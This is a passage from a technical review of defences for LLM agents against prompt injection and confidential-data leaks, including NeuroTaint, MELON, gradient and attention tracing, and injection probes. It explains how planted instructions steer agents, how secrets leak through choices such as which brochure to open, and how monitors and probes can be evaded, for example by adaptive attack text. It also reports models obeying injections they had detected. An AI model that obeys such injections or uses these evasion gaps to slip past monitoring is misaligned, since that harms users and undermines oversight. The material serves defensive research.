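2. It measures how likely the model would be to write the same draft from the remaining documents.
3. If the draft is almost as likely as before, the model writes a new reply from those documents alone.
4. The software discards the draft and returns the new reply with the narrower label.

The second step uses perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each token. If that mean is 0.8 with the memo and 0.7 without it, perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 1.43. This 0.18 increase is within the 0.2 tolerance that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents, so the software would drop the memo. A draft mentioning "the $42 million sale" would be much less likely without the memo, so that draft would keep the restrictive label.

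The new reply can legitimately carry the narrower label because the model wrote it without the memo, so it can't contain anything from the memo. If the software relabelled the original draft instead, safety would depend on its estimate of what the model had used. With a new reply, a wrong estimate may make the reply less useful but can't cause it to include the price.

In a test with 14 documents per question, the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions. The test repeated facts across documents, so more than one set could be right. For one question, documents A, B and C were sufficient, and so were A and D. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right sets at most 13% of the time. In a test on news articles, the smaller of two Llama-2 models found the less restrictive label in 57% of the cases where one existed. But 23% of the labels it relaxed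 left out an article that the answer needed, an error that writing a new answer makes harmless.

The search can require a lot of computation. If all 14 documents have different labels, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets to consider, though a system with only two labels needs one comparison.

The software's choice of label can also leak the secret, because that choice can depend on it. Suppose the assistant opens the standard brochure when it has no price. If the price is $38 million, the assistant still chooses the standard brochure, so the software drops the memo and allows the request. If the price is $42 million, the assistant chooses the large-account brochure, so the software keeps the restrictive label and blocks the request. The supplier can tell the two cases apart by whether a request arrives, as with the simple run-time labels for ordinary programs.

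The company can close this loophole by fixing the label before the model reads anything. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if the destination is known in advance, the software can skip the search and retrieve only permitted documents. They compare their method to secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level.

### Hiding what looks irrelevant

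*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a screener to predict which parts of the context the agent's next step needs. The software combines the labels of those parts, hides everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one, and has the agent choose its tool call using only what remains. If the call still violates the policy, the software asks the user.

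One version of the screener is a second language model that reads the marked-up context and lists the relevant parts. The other is a small trained network that uses attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token. These weights come from a separate open model, so the network doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

Zhong and colleagues tested both on 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. For each tool call, they checked whether the system had identified exactly the categories of private data involved.

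| Method | Exact label found |
|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 22.3% |
| Label every call with all private data | 56.7% |
| Attention screener | 57.3% |
| Model judge | 70.0% |

The attention screener was barely more accurate than labelling everything, but it reduced unnecessary approval requests from 11 of the 37 tasks to 6. The judge reduced them to 3. Each screener also failed to request a necessary approval in 4 tasks. The software hides the private data in such cases, so the likely result is a failed task rather than a leak.

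Zhong and colleagues say a screener's mistakes can't compromise security. That holds for what the agent writes after the software has hidden the data, but RTBAS has the same loophole as the label search, because the screener reads the whole context, including the price, before deciding what to hide. Either screener roughly doubled the cost and running time on a set of banking tasks.

### Repeating the step without the user's request

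*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a tool call depends on the user's request. If the agent would make the same call without the request, it is probably following instructions in the data. At each step, the model runs a second time on the same tool results, but with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. This prompt asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds. The software stores the tool calls from these second runs and raises an alarm if the agent's real call closely resembles one of them. It stores the calls because the agent may finish the user's task before turning to the attacker's.

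On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the method reduced the average success rate of attacks from 16% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80% to 68%, and it doubles the number of model calls. It raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, all of them cases where the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real risks, but a company whose employees work this way would still have to deal with the alarms.

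The method can catch an assistant that obeys the supplier's planted request, but it doesn't track the price. If the assistant mentions the sale in a reply the employee asked for, the second run would not be expected to send that reply, so nothing matches. The software compares emails only by recipient and ignores the message. It also ignores the agent's answer to the user, and 48 of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined worked through that answer, as did EchoLeak.

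### Auditing the log with NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs data flows from an agent's log after a run, so it can help investigate a leak but can't stop one. It builds a graph linking each source to later tool calls, and saves a record of the source with anything the agent stores in memory. If the agent saves a confidential forecast on Monday and puts it in a report on Thursday, the graph still connects the forecast to the report.

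For each call that could send data out, NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the arguments. It tries four methods in turn:

- It searches for a unique code that it added to the source text.
- It measures how much wording the two texts share.
- It compares their meaning, using vectors from a small language model.
- It repeats the comparison of meaning on short passages, in case a long document hides the relevant one.

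Comparing meanings could link "a little over forty million" to the memo, but Shim and colleagues warn that such similarity scores are unreliable for short or restructured text, and a web address is both short and restructured.

If nothing matches, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces one source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and a judge model predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. For the brochure, the result would depend on how accurately the judge predicts what the assistant would have done without the memo.

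Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to test this. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and in half of the scenarios data from the source reaches or influences the final call. The table shows how many scenarios NeuroTaint flagged, compared with a version of FIDES that looks for known paths between sources and sinks.

| Scenario | Total | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
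| Text copied from the source | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| One passage from a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow through memory or between agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on the choice of action only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other real flows | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| No flow, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, but the model already knew the answer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
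| Other cases with no flow | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 real flows. In ten, repeated paraphrasing or storage had weakened the resemblance to the source, and in the other three, the source had influenced only the agent's action. NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms, 14 of them in scenarios where the output shared a topic with the source but didn't draw on it. It flagged every such scenario.

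NeuroTaint flagged every harmless message in this test that shared a topic with something confidential. This matters more than the overall false-alarm rate of 8%, because such messages are common in offices. If they made up half of an agent's harmless messages and NeuroTaint flagged them all, it would raise an alarm on about half of all harmless messages. Fourteen scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, however. Cai and colleagues also mention a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If this means they used it for the harmless scenarios, the reported false-alarm rate is too low, since a company wouldn't know in advance which cases were harmless and so couldn't apply the stricter threshold only to those.

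The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it. The tested version raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. In the original design, every call made after the model reads a labelled source carries that source's label, so it shouldn't miss a flow within one session unless a label is missing. The 106 false alarms are expected because FIDES restricts everything the source could have influenced. The 25 missed flows through memory or between agents do show that labels must stay attached to stored data.

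In Cai and colleagues' main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate was 93.5%. The rate fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent. They suggest that this was partly because the stronger model stopped many attacks before any data reached the sink, leaving no flow to detect. When Claude Opus 4.6 instead reviewed the 203 scenarios flagged in the main test, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight real flows.

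### When the secret appears twice

Removing one source at a time fails when two sources contain the same secret. Suppose the assistant has read the board memo and an email from the company's bank, both giving the price as $42 million. It opens the large-account brochure if either document shows a price above $40 million, and the standard one otherwise. Removing only one of the documents therefore doesn't change which brochure it opens.

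| What the assistant can read | Brochure it opens |
|---|---|
| Memo and bank email | large-account |
| Bank email only | large-account |
| Memo only | large-account |
| Neither | standard |

Removing either the memo or the bank email alone doesn't change the choice, because the other is enough to produce it. Testing one source at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered, although the price determined the choice. Courts face the same problem when either of two causes would have been enough to produce a harm. NeuroTaint allows for decisions that need two sources together, but here one is enough, so even a perfect judge would answer both of its questions correctly and miss the leak.

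Xu and colleagues proved this result in general and measured the effect on four models. In cases where the output contained a value from the prompt, they tested whether removing that value could distinguish it from unrelated text. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.97 with one copy of the value in the prompt, but fell to 0.54 to 0.69 with two extra copies, where 0.5 is guessing. Replacing the value with a different one worked better, at 0.88 to 0.92, perhaps because the new value conflicts with the remaining copies.

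Agents produce such copies in normal work. Emails quote earlier emails. If the assistant has already written the finance director a note about the sale, that note stays in its context after a test removes the memo.

Testing every combination of sources would solve the problem of copies, but the number of combinations doubles with each added source. It is more practical to remove all the data the supplier isn't allowed to read in one step, as the label search does. That removes both copies of the price, though it doesn't show which document the assistant used.

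Even then, the test compares the real price with only one alternative. If the assistant opens the large-account brochure by default when it has no price, it will still open that brochure after both documents are removed, even though a price of $38 million would have led it to open the standard one. Xu and colleagues found 84 cases in which one replacement value left a model's output unchanged and another changed it. The removal test detected fewer than half of them.

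## Can attention and gradients trace data through the model?

Removing a document from the context shows what the model does without it. With access to the model's internals, researchers can instead leave the document in place and measure how strongly each part of it affects the next token. Two methods from 2026 do this, one using gradients and the other attention. Both have computer-checked proofs, which makes them the closest thing to taint tracking inside a model, but the proofs cover less than a taint tracker would need.

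### Measuring the effect of small changes

A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. In *GIF* (short for geometric information flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) consider adding a small random change to the embeddings of one span of text, such as the price in the board memo. They bound how much an observer could learn about that change from the model's next token.

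The quantity they bound is mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing the token reduces uncertainty about the random change. An exact calculation would have to average the model's output over every possible change, so they approximate it with three matrices:

- The Jacobian **J** records how fast each number in the model's final hidden state changes as each number in the span's embeddings changes.
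- The output matrix **W** turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. A standard function then converts these scores into probabilities *p*.
- The Fisher matrix **F** = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ describes how strongly a change in the scores moves the probabilities.

Together these give **A** = √**F** **W** **J**, where √**F** is the matrix whose square is **F**. If the random change has variance τ in every coordinate, the GIF score is

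½ log det(**I** + τ**AA**ᵀ),

where **I** is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. Each independent direction in which the span can move the output adds a term ½ log(1 + τλ), and λ is larger the further the output moves.

Suppose the assistant is choosing between the two brochures, and increasing one number in the price's embedding raises the large-account brochure's score by *a* per unit. The formula then reduces to ½ log₂(1 + τ*a*²*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the assistant chooses that brochure. If τ*a*² = 1 and both brochures are equally likely (*p* = 0.5), the result is about 0.16 bits.

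### What "local" leaves out

Štorek and colleagues prove a property they call local soundness. If *U* is the random change and *Y* the next token, then

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ log det(**I** + τ**AA**ᵀ) + *o*(τ) as τ → 0,

where *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For small enough changes, the score therefore doesn't understate the flow by more than a negligible amount. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

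The theorem covers only small changes to an embedding, but changing the price from $42 million to $38 million replaces one token's embedding with another's, which may be far away. Noninterference, by contrast, requires comparing every possible price. The theorem also covers only the next token after one particular prompt, and it gives no figure for the error at any particular τ.

The scores are in bits, but they measure how visible random changes to a passage would be, not how much of a secret has leaked. A price that is a whole number of millions from 1 to 64 can leak at most 6 bits, whatever score its embedding gets. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The planted instruction scores 82 bits, the developer's instructions 27 and the remaining text 16.

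Even the score itself is hard to compute exactly, because an exact Jacobian requires one backward pass through the model for each number in the hidden state, or 2,880 passes for GPT-OSS 120B. Štorek and colleagues instead estimate a simpler quantity, the sum of the λ values, from a few random directions. In a test on 150 output tokens, an estimate from just one direction gave almost the same ranking of input tokens as the exact method, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The sizes of the scores were less reliable, with a relative error of 36% even with 64 directions, so in practice the method serves to rank parts of the context by influence.

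### How well gradients find attacks and private data

The tests used runs by six open-weight models on AgentDojo and MSB, which contain injection attacks, and on AgentDAM, the data-minimization benchmark. For each tool call, Štorek and colleagues took the 50 most influential tokens and calculated what share belonged to the planted instruction or the private data. If the signal is useful, this share should be higher in runs where something went wrong. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the six models.

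| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of the chosen token's score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention screener from RTBAS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

GIF is clearly better than the attention screener, but barely better than a plain gradient without the Fisher matrix. It did worst on the only confidentiality test, and that test assumed the private tokens were already identified. On a sample from all three benchmarks, GIF's AUROC was on average 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, which had to identify the influential tokens by reading the run. GIF cost about $16 per model tested, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5.

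A passage can influence a call without making it improper. The assistant needs the supplier's email to answer it, and the bank needs the price. Štorek and colleagues therefore also tried giving a language model the one to three most influential passages and asking it to allow or deny each call. It did about as well as the same model reading the whole run, or better, scoring 0.97 to 1.22 times as high. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing it one passage cut token use by 63–73%. A language model still makes the final decision, as in FlowSeal.

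The gradients can come from a smaller model than the agent's own. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters analyzed AgentDojo runs by GPT-OSS 120B, which is 200 times larger, no measure of the reviewer's accuracy changed by more than 0.9 percentage points. This would let a company monitor an agent whose internals it can't access. However, the theorem's bound, when computed from the small model's Jacobian, applies only to the small model.

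In another example, an agent turned private notes into a public Reddit comment that named a neighbour but left out the neighbour's address. The address had a GIF score of zero, while attention attributed 9% of the output to it. Štorek and colleagues describe this as certifying zero flow, which goes further than their theorem. A zero score means only that tiny changes to the address wouldn't have affected the comment, so a different address still might have.

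### When the model is nearly certain

The difference between small and large changes matters most when the model gives one next token a probability close to 1. For a choice between two options, the Fisher matrix includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance of the choice. This factor falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. In the brochure example, the GIF score falls with it, from 0.16 bits to 0.0007 bits, even if the price completely determines the choice.

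Suppose the log-odds of the large-account brochure are 3.45 times the amount by which the price exceeds $40 million.

| Price | Probability of the large-account brochure | Change in probability per extra million |
|---|---|---|
| $38 million | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| $40 million | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| $42 million | 0.999 | 0.003 |

If the price were $38 million instead of $42 million, the assistant would almost certainly open the other brochure. But a slight change from either price has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero at both and makes the price seem unimportant.

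Xu and colleagues prove that this failure is general. As the probability of the chosen token approaches 1, its gradient and the Fisher score both shrink towards zero, provided the Jacobian stays bounded. They also construct a model in which both are arbitrarily small, although a larger change to the input reverses the output. In about a fifth of Qwen3-8B's outputs in their data, the average probability left to other tokens was less than 1%. They tested GIF on the most confident fifth of outputs from each of four models. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the next token, and between 0.63 and 0.75 when they summed the scores for the first 32 tokens.

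These results look much worse than those on AgentDojo and MSB, and the way each team used the scores may explain part of the gap. For a single two-way choice, *p*(1 − *p*) scales every input's score equally, so it doesn't change which input ranks highest. But it matters when a monitor applies one threshold to many calls, because the scores for confident calls fall below it. Štorek and colleagues mainly ranked tokens within a call, while Xu and colleagues compared scores across calls. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of GIF, which could explain some of the difference.

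### Are tool names confident outputs?

A model is probably confident when it outputs a tool name, since it is choosing from a short list and the user's request often makes the choice obvious. The available evidence is indirect. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models' own probabilities could identify incorrect tool calls. The probability of the whole call identified them with an average AUROC of 0.76 on a mix of tasks, so the models were not equally certain of every call. Counting only the tokens that carry meaning left this figure essentially unchanged, as expected if the models were almost certain of the remaining tokens, such as brackets.

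A model's high confidence in a tool name is a poor sign that it chose the right tool. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* that the probability a model assigned to the name it wrote separated wrong calls from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67 across four models. These figures are imprecise because each model made only 13 to 61 errors, but they suggest that a monitor shouldn't treat a confident call as safe.

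These results don't show how often an agent is 99.9% sure of a tool or a destination. A company could measure this for its own agent by logging the probabilities, if the model provides them. Free text should cause fewer problems for gradients, because there are many ways to word a sentence about the price. Gradients are most likely to fail when the agent only chooses between two brochures, which also leaves the least evidence in the log.

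### What attention can and can't rule out

In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information between token positions. Each layer has many attention heads. For every position, a head gives each earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then sums information from those positions in proportion to the weights.

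Xu and colleagues prove that, to first order, an earlier token can influence a later position through a head only in proportion to the attention weight that position gives it. The token acts through the information it contributes and through its effect on the weights, and both effects contain that weight as a factor. Applying this layer by layer shows that first-order influence must follow a route of attention from the input to the output. Like "local", "first-order" limits the result to small changes.

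This result seldom rules out an input completely, because ordinary attention gives every earlier token a weight above zero, and a small weight doesn't prove that the input had no effect. In one constructed example, a head divides its attention between a secret *u* and an unrelated token, and the secret's weight is 1/(1 + *e*^(−20*u*)). At *u* = −1 the weight is about two billionths. At *u* = 1 it is almost 1, and the output changes. The secret therefore determines the output even when its weight is close to zero, much as a skipped assignment reveals the price in an ordinary program.

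Heavy attention to an input doesn't prove that the model used it either, since one head can cancel out what another contributes. Attention may track use more reliably in real models than in these constructions. In all 11,746 cases where an input had affected Qwen3-8B's output, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads gave that input a weight of 1% or more. This makes attention useful evidence, but not proof.

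The theorem also doesn't cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with a running memory. In these models, a token can affect the output without receiving any attention, by causing the memory to discard earlier information.

### Local flow and reach

A monitor must detect whether an output depends on a secret in a way that matters, which differs from whether tiny changes to the secret would affect the output. Xu and colleagues call this broader relationship "reach". An input reaches an output if the output visibly copies or transforms it, or if the input determines something about the output, such as a decision, a number or the format. The price reaches both an address ending in "a-little-over-forty-million" and the request for the large-account brochure, though the local flow to the brochure request may be almost zero.

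Reach has no formula, so the tool Sightline learns to recognize it from examples. It runs a model once over a recorded prompt and output, and measures the attention from the output to each input. For each attention head, it records the average attention, the highest attention, and the input's share of the head's attention to the prompt. A linear classifier combines these numbers, 3,456 for Qwen3-8B, into a score. In one example, an input that determined the output scored +5.7, and a delimiter that the model had read but not used scored −6.7.

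The classifier has to be able to count attention from some heads as evidence that the model did not use the data. This makes the classifier more accurate, but the theorem about attention no longer guarantees its decisions.

The labels on the training examples are uncertain. Three language models judged whether each input had reached the output, based on a single prompt and output. They can recognize a copied price this way, but they can't tell from one run whether the price determined the choice of brochure. On 200 examples, agreement among the three models and two of the paper's authors was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They could agree and still be wrong about what the model would have done with another price.

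A separate test avoided this problem by planting a unique name, number or address in the prompt. The output repeated it in 476 cases, and Sightline detected all of them. All were copies, which other methods can also find.

### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Sightline still needs a threshold below which it drops an input's label. Xu and colleagues choose one by conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits the chance of missing a true flow without assuming that the classifier is accurate. It works as follows:

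1. Collect examples from many groups of related code repositories, with a judgment of which inputs reached the output.
2. In each group, pick a random place in the code where an input reached the model's output, then pick one such input at random and record its score.
3. Sort the *n* recorded scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and calculate *k* = α(*n* + 1), rounded down. The *k*-th lowest score is the threshold.
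5. In new calls, keep the label of any input that scores at or above the threshold, and drop the others.

With 999 groups and a miss rate of 1%, *k* is 10. If a new flow comes from the same population as the other 999, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The software misses the flow only if the score falls in one of the ten lowest places, which has a chance of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. With fewer than 99 groups, *k* would be 0 and the software couldn't drop any labels.

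The argument works for any score: even a poor one meets the target for misses, although it removes few unnecessary labels. But it assumes that new calls resemble the calibration calls, and an attacker who chooses the text can break that assumption. The 1% is also an average over many programs. Flows in one program tend to be missed together, so a company whose assistant always uses the same template could have a much higher miss rate.

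### How many labels Sightline removes

The main test used calls from 2,103 groups of repositories that were not in Sightline's training data. Every method was calibrated to a 1% miss rate and missed about 1% of true flows in the test, but the methods differed greatly in how many unnecessary labels they removed.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
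| Sightline | 65.6% | 58.5% | 61.6% | 43.9% |
| Best of seven other methods | 29.4% | 22.4% | 37.7% | 26.8% |
| GIF, added over 32 tokens | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 12.1% |

GIF does badly here because it gives low scores to confident outputs. To avoid missing data flows into those outputs, calibration has to lower the threshold almost to zero, so hardly any input falls below it. A probe trained on the model's hidden states with the same examples as Sightline removed 18.8% to 24.2% of unnecessary labels. For this task, the attention patterns were more informative than the hidden states. They also remained informative when the prompt contained extra copies of a value, a case where tests that remove one source at a time fail.

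Sightline still removed labels from 43.8–60.1% of the unused inputs when the calibration examples came from a different collection of repositories. However, only 12–14% of inputs were unused, so even the best result removed labels from about 9% of all inputs.

The average miss rate understates how often true flows are missed when the model is confident in its output, which matters for tool calls. With a 5% target miss rate on Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows in the most confident fifth of outputs, and GIF missed 27.4%. Calibrating separately for each confidence level largely solved this. With a 1% target, it kept Sightline's miss rate below 1% at every level, and Sightline still removed 42.5–61.0% of unnecessary labels.

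The method is fast enough to run on every call. It took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds on recorded calls and added about 2% to the time Qwen3-8B needed to write an answer. It can also use an open model to analyze a closed model's calls, with little loss of accuracy on average.

The main reason to be cautious about these results is that they come from individual model calls in ordinary programs, not from the steps of an agent with a mailbox. The values in the prompts were also reconstructed by a language model from the surrounding code, because recording real ones would have required access to each program's users and services. Three authors judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. Xu and colleagues implemented all seven competing methods themselves, although they gave each the same data and rule for choosing a threshold.

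### The test on an agent

Xu and colleagues ran a test closer to the email assistant, using 120 tool-calling steps from runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent faced AgentDojo's attacks. With a 5% target, Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels from inputs the call hadn't used and missed 3.9% of true flows. The next best method removed 38.3% of the labels.

They then applied an integrity policy like the one in FIDES, which blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. Keeping every label would also have blocked all 34, so the useful finding is that Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels without letting an attack through. Zero failures in 34 calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The experiment also replayed recorded steps, so it doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete.

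This test didn't measure confidentiality. A planted instruction often supplies part of the call, such as the attacker's address, and copied text is relatively easy to trace. But the price might affect only which harmless page the assistant opens. A test for leaks would need to include such choices and paraphrases, and count how often Sightline wrongly removed a confidential label.

Sightline, like the label search, picks a label after the model has read the secret, so blocking a request can reveal something about the price.

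### Building origin marks into the model

Engineers can give the model the origin of each piece of text instead of reconstructing it. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) modify existing models so that every token carries a mark for its origin. The mark is 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's request and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted text from outside. The surrounding software assigns the marks, so an attacker can't change them by wording an email differently.

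The modified model adds a learned vector for the origin to each token's embedding. It also adds a learned number to each attention score before converting the scores into weights. This number depends on the origins of both the attending token and the token it attends to, and it starts out strongly negative when a token from the user's text or the model's own output attends to untrusted text. A value of −10, for example, would divide an untrusted token's weight relative to other tokens by about 22,000.

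The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The first column covers the same kind of attack that was in the training data, and the other three cover attacks from different datasets.

| Version of the model | Familiar attacks | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Retrained without origin marks | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
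| Retrained with origin marks | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with the attention adjustment switched off | 72.0% | 77.8% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Retraining alone stops most attacks, and the marks help mainly with unfamiliar ones. The last row shows that the protection comes from the attention adjustment. Even when attackers had full access to the model and used its gradients to optimize their text, it cut their success rate from about 50% to below 2%.

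These models need retraining, which makes the approach more expensive than adding a monitor. Zhang and colleagues used eight 80 GB A100 GPUs to train models of up to 8 billion parameters. The first stage used 105,000 general examples to adapt the models to the new components, and the second used about 60,000 examples to teach them to ignore marked text. Skipping the first stage barely affected security but made the models much less useful. On general requests, a judge preferred the fully trained models' answers to the original models' answers 43–61% of the time, depending on the model. Without the first stage, this fell to 18–29%.

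The general requests contained no untrusted documents, so they didn't test how well the models work with outside text. This is the main limitation, because the modified model suppresses everything marked as untrusted, including useful information. In the training data, only the planted instruction was marked as untrusted, and the document around it was treated as trusted. A company wouldn't know in advance which sentence in a supplier's email was planted, and if it marked the whole email as untrusted, the assistant would struggle to answer the supplier's questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest distinguishing more finely between sources, or combining weaker suppression with a detector for planted instructions.

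Their experiments concern which instructions the model follows, not which secrets it reveals, but the same mechanism could in principle stop text written for the supplier from drawing on the memo. Reducing attention to the memo wouldn't be enough, because even a very small weight can still let information through. Setting the weight to exactly zero on every route from the memo to the message would prevent the price in the memo from affecting the message, whatever that price was, as long as the memo's length stayed the same. But the assistant would then write to the supplier as if it had never read the memo, and a company can get that result without retraining by leaving the memo out of the context.

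## What do probes for prompt injection detect?

Attention and gradients can help estimate which text influenced a tool call. A probe for prompt injection estimates only whether the agent has just read planted instructions. It reuses a hidden state that the model already computes, so running it on every tool result takes almost no extra compute. Anthropic already uses such probes in its products. It is less clear how much of their accuracy comes from detecting the injection and how much from other differences between the test cases.

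### From two hidden states to one

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi et al., 2024) introduced TaskTracker, an early method. The software records the model's hidden states twice, once after the model processes the user's task and again after it also processes the outside data. A classifier then examines the difference. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarize the supplier's email. If the email contains only delivery terms, the hidden states should still reflect the task of summarizing. If it also contains an instruction to forward the sale price, they should shift towards a second task.

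Dong and colleagues note that most work of this kind dealt with single exchanges, whereas an agent reads many tool results over many turns. Their linear probe checks for an attack in the latest tool result using only the hidden state just before the reply. The best layer differs between models, so they train a separate probe at each layer. The signal was strongest in layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and in layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3.

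The probes were trained and tested on AgentDojo runs by eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The runs combined four simulated settings, four versions of the developer's instructions and six attack wordings. Eight of these combinations were used for training. The strictest test used 16 others, with settings, instructions and attack wordings that did not appear in training.

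On that test, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. These figures are slightly optimistic because Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer using the test data. The signal is still easy to find. A probe for GLM-5.2 trained on a single combination reached 0.944, and one for Qwen3-8B trained on 256 examples reached 0.909. On transcripts from other models, a probe on Qwen3-8B worked about as well as those models' own probes. A company could therefore run a small open model alongside a closed one and monitor the small model's hidden states.

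The signal weakens as the agent gets closer to acting. The table shows the best AUROC at three points in the same turn.

| Where the probe reads the hidden state | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the reply | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| After the model's reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| After the model has written the tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

A monitor can save the earlier score, so this needn't make it worse at detecting injections. But only the last row describes a moment when the tool, the recipient and the arguments exist. A monitor could also inspect the email about to be sent at that moment, which is when the hidden state contains the least information about the injection.

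### Encoding an attack and obeying it anyway

This signal may have little effect on a model's behaviour. A probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states detected almost without error when the model had read an attack, yet 47.2% of attacks succeeded in the hardest settings. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. They had GPT-5.4 review the model's written reasoning and tool call at 634 moments where the probe had correctly detected an attack. In 31% of cases, the model never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. In 47%, it mentioned the risk but failed to defend itself, and in the remaining 22% it reasoned and acted safely.

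The signal was present before the models were trained to be assistants. A probe on the base version of Qwen3-8B reached 0.964. The probe therefore doesn't depend on a defence learned in that training, and a high score is poor evidence that the model will refuse.

Dong and colleagues built a defence that uses the probe as a trigger. When the probe's score passes 0.5, the software inserts a few sentences at the start of the model's reasoning to remind it that a tool result may contain a planted task and that it must stick to what the user asked. The intervention stays on for the next three turns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

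| Model | No defence | Reminder after every tool result | Inserted reasoning at every turn | Inserted reasoning when the probe triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
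| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The inserted reasoning stops about as many attacks without the probe. The probe makes the insertions selective, which lets the agent complete more ordinary tasks. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, a fixed reminder after each tool result did about as well without a probe.

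The defence still leaves the final decision to the model. In one failure, the defence inserted a warning against planted tasks, and the model reasoned correctly about which Paris restaurant to recommend. But it then made a tool call that emailed the user's request and the restaurant notes to the attacker's address.

### What the adaptive attacks left untested

An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it, so Dong and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. In one, another language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text and kept the versions that made the agent obey. In the other, they added a sentence telling the model not to encode any awareness of the injection in its hidden states. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.956 and 1.000.

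Neither attack used the probe's score. The rewriting selected text that fooled the agent, whether or not the probe detected it. The added sentence assumes that a model can change its hidden states on request, and it may make the attack easier to detect because it is another suspicious instruction. A harder test would search for text that makes the agent obey and keeps the probe's score low. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run one. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that earlier work has shown that attackers can optimize their text so that hidden states look harmless. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test such attacks either, so it is unknown how hard these probes are to evade.

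### A gibberish banner with the same score

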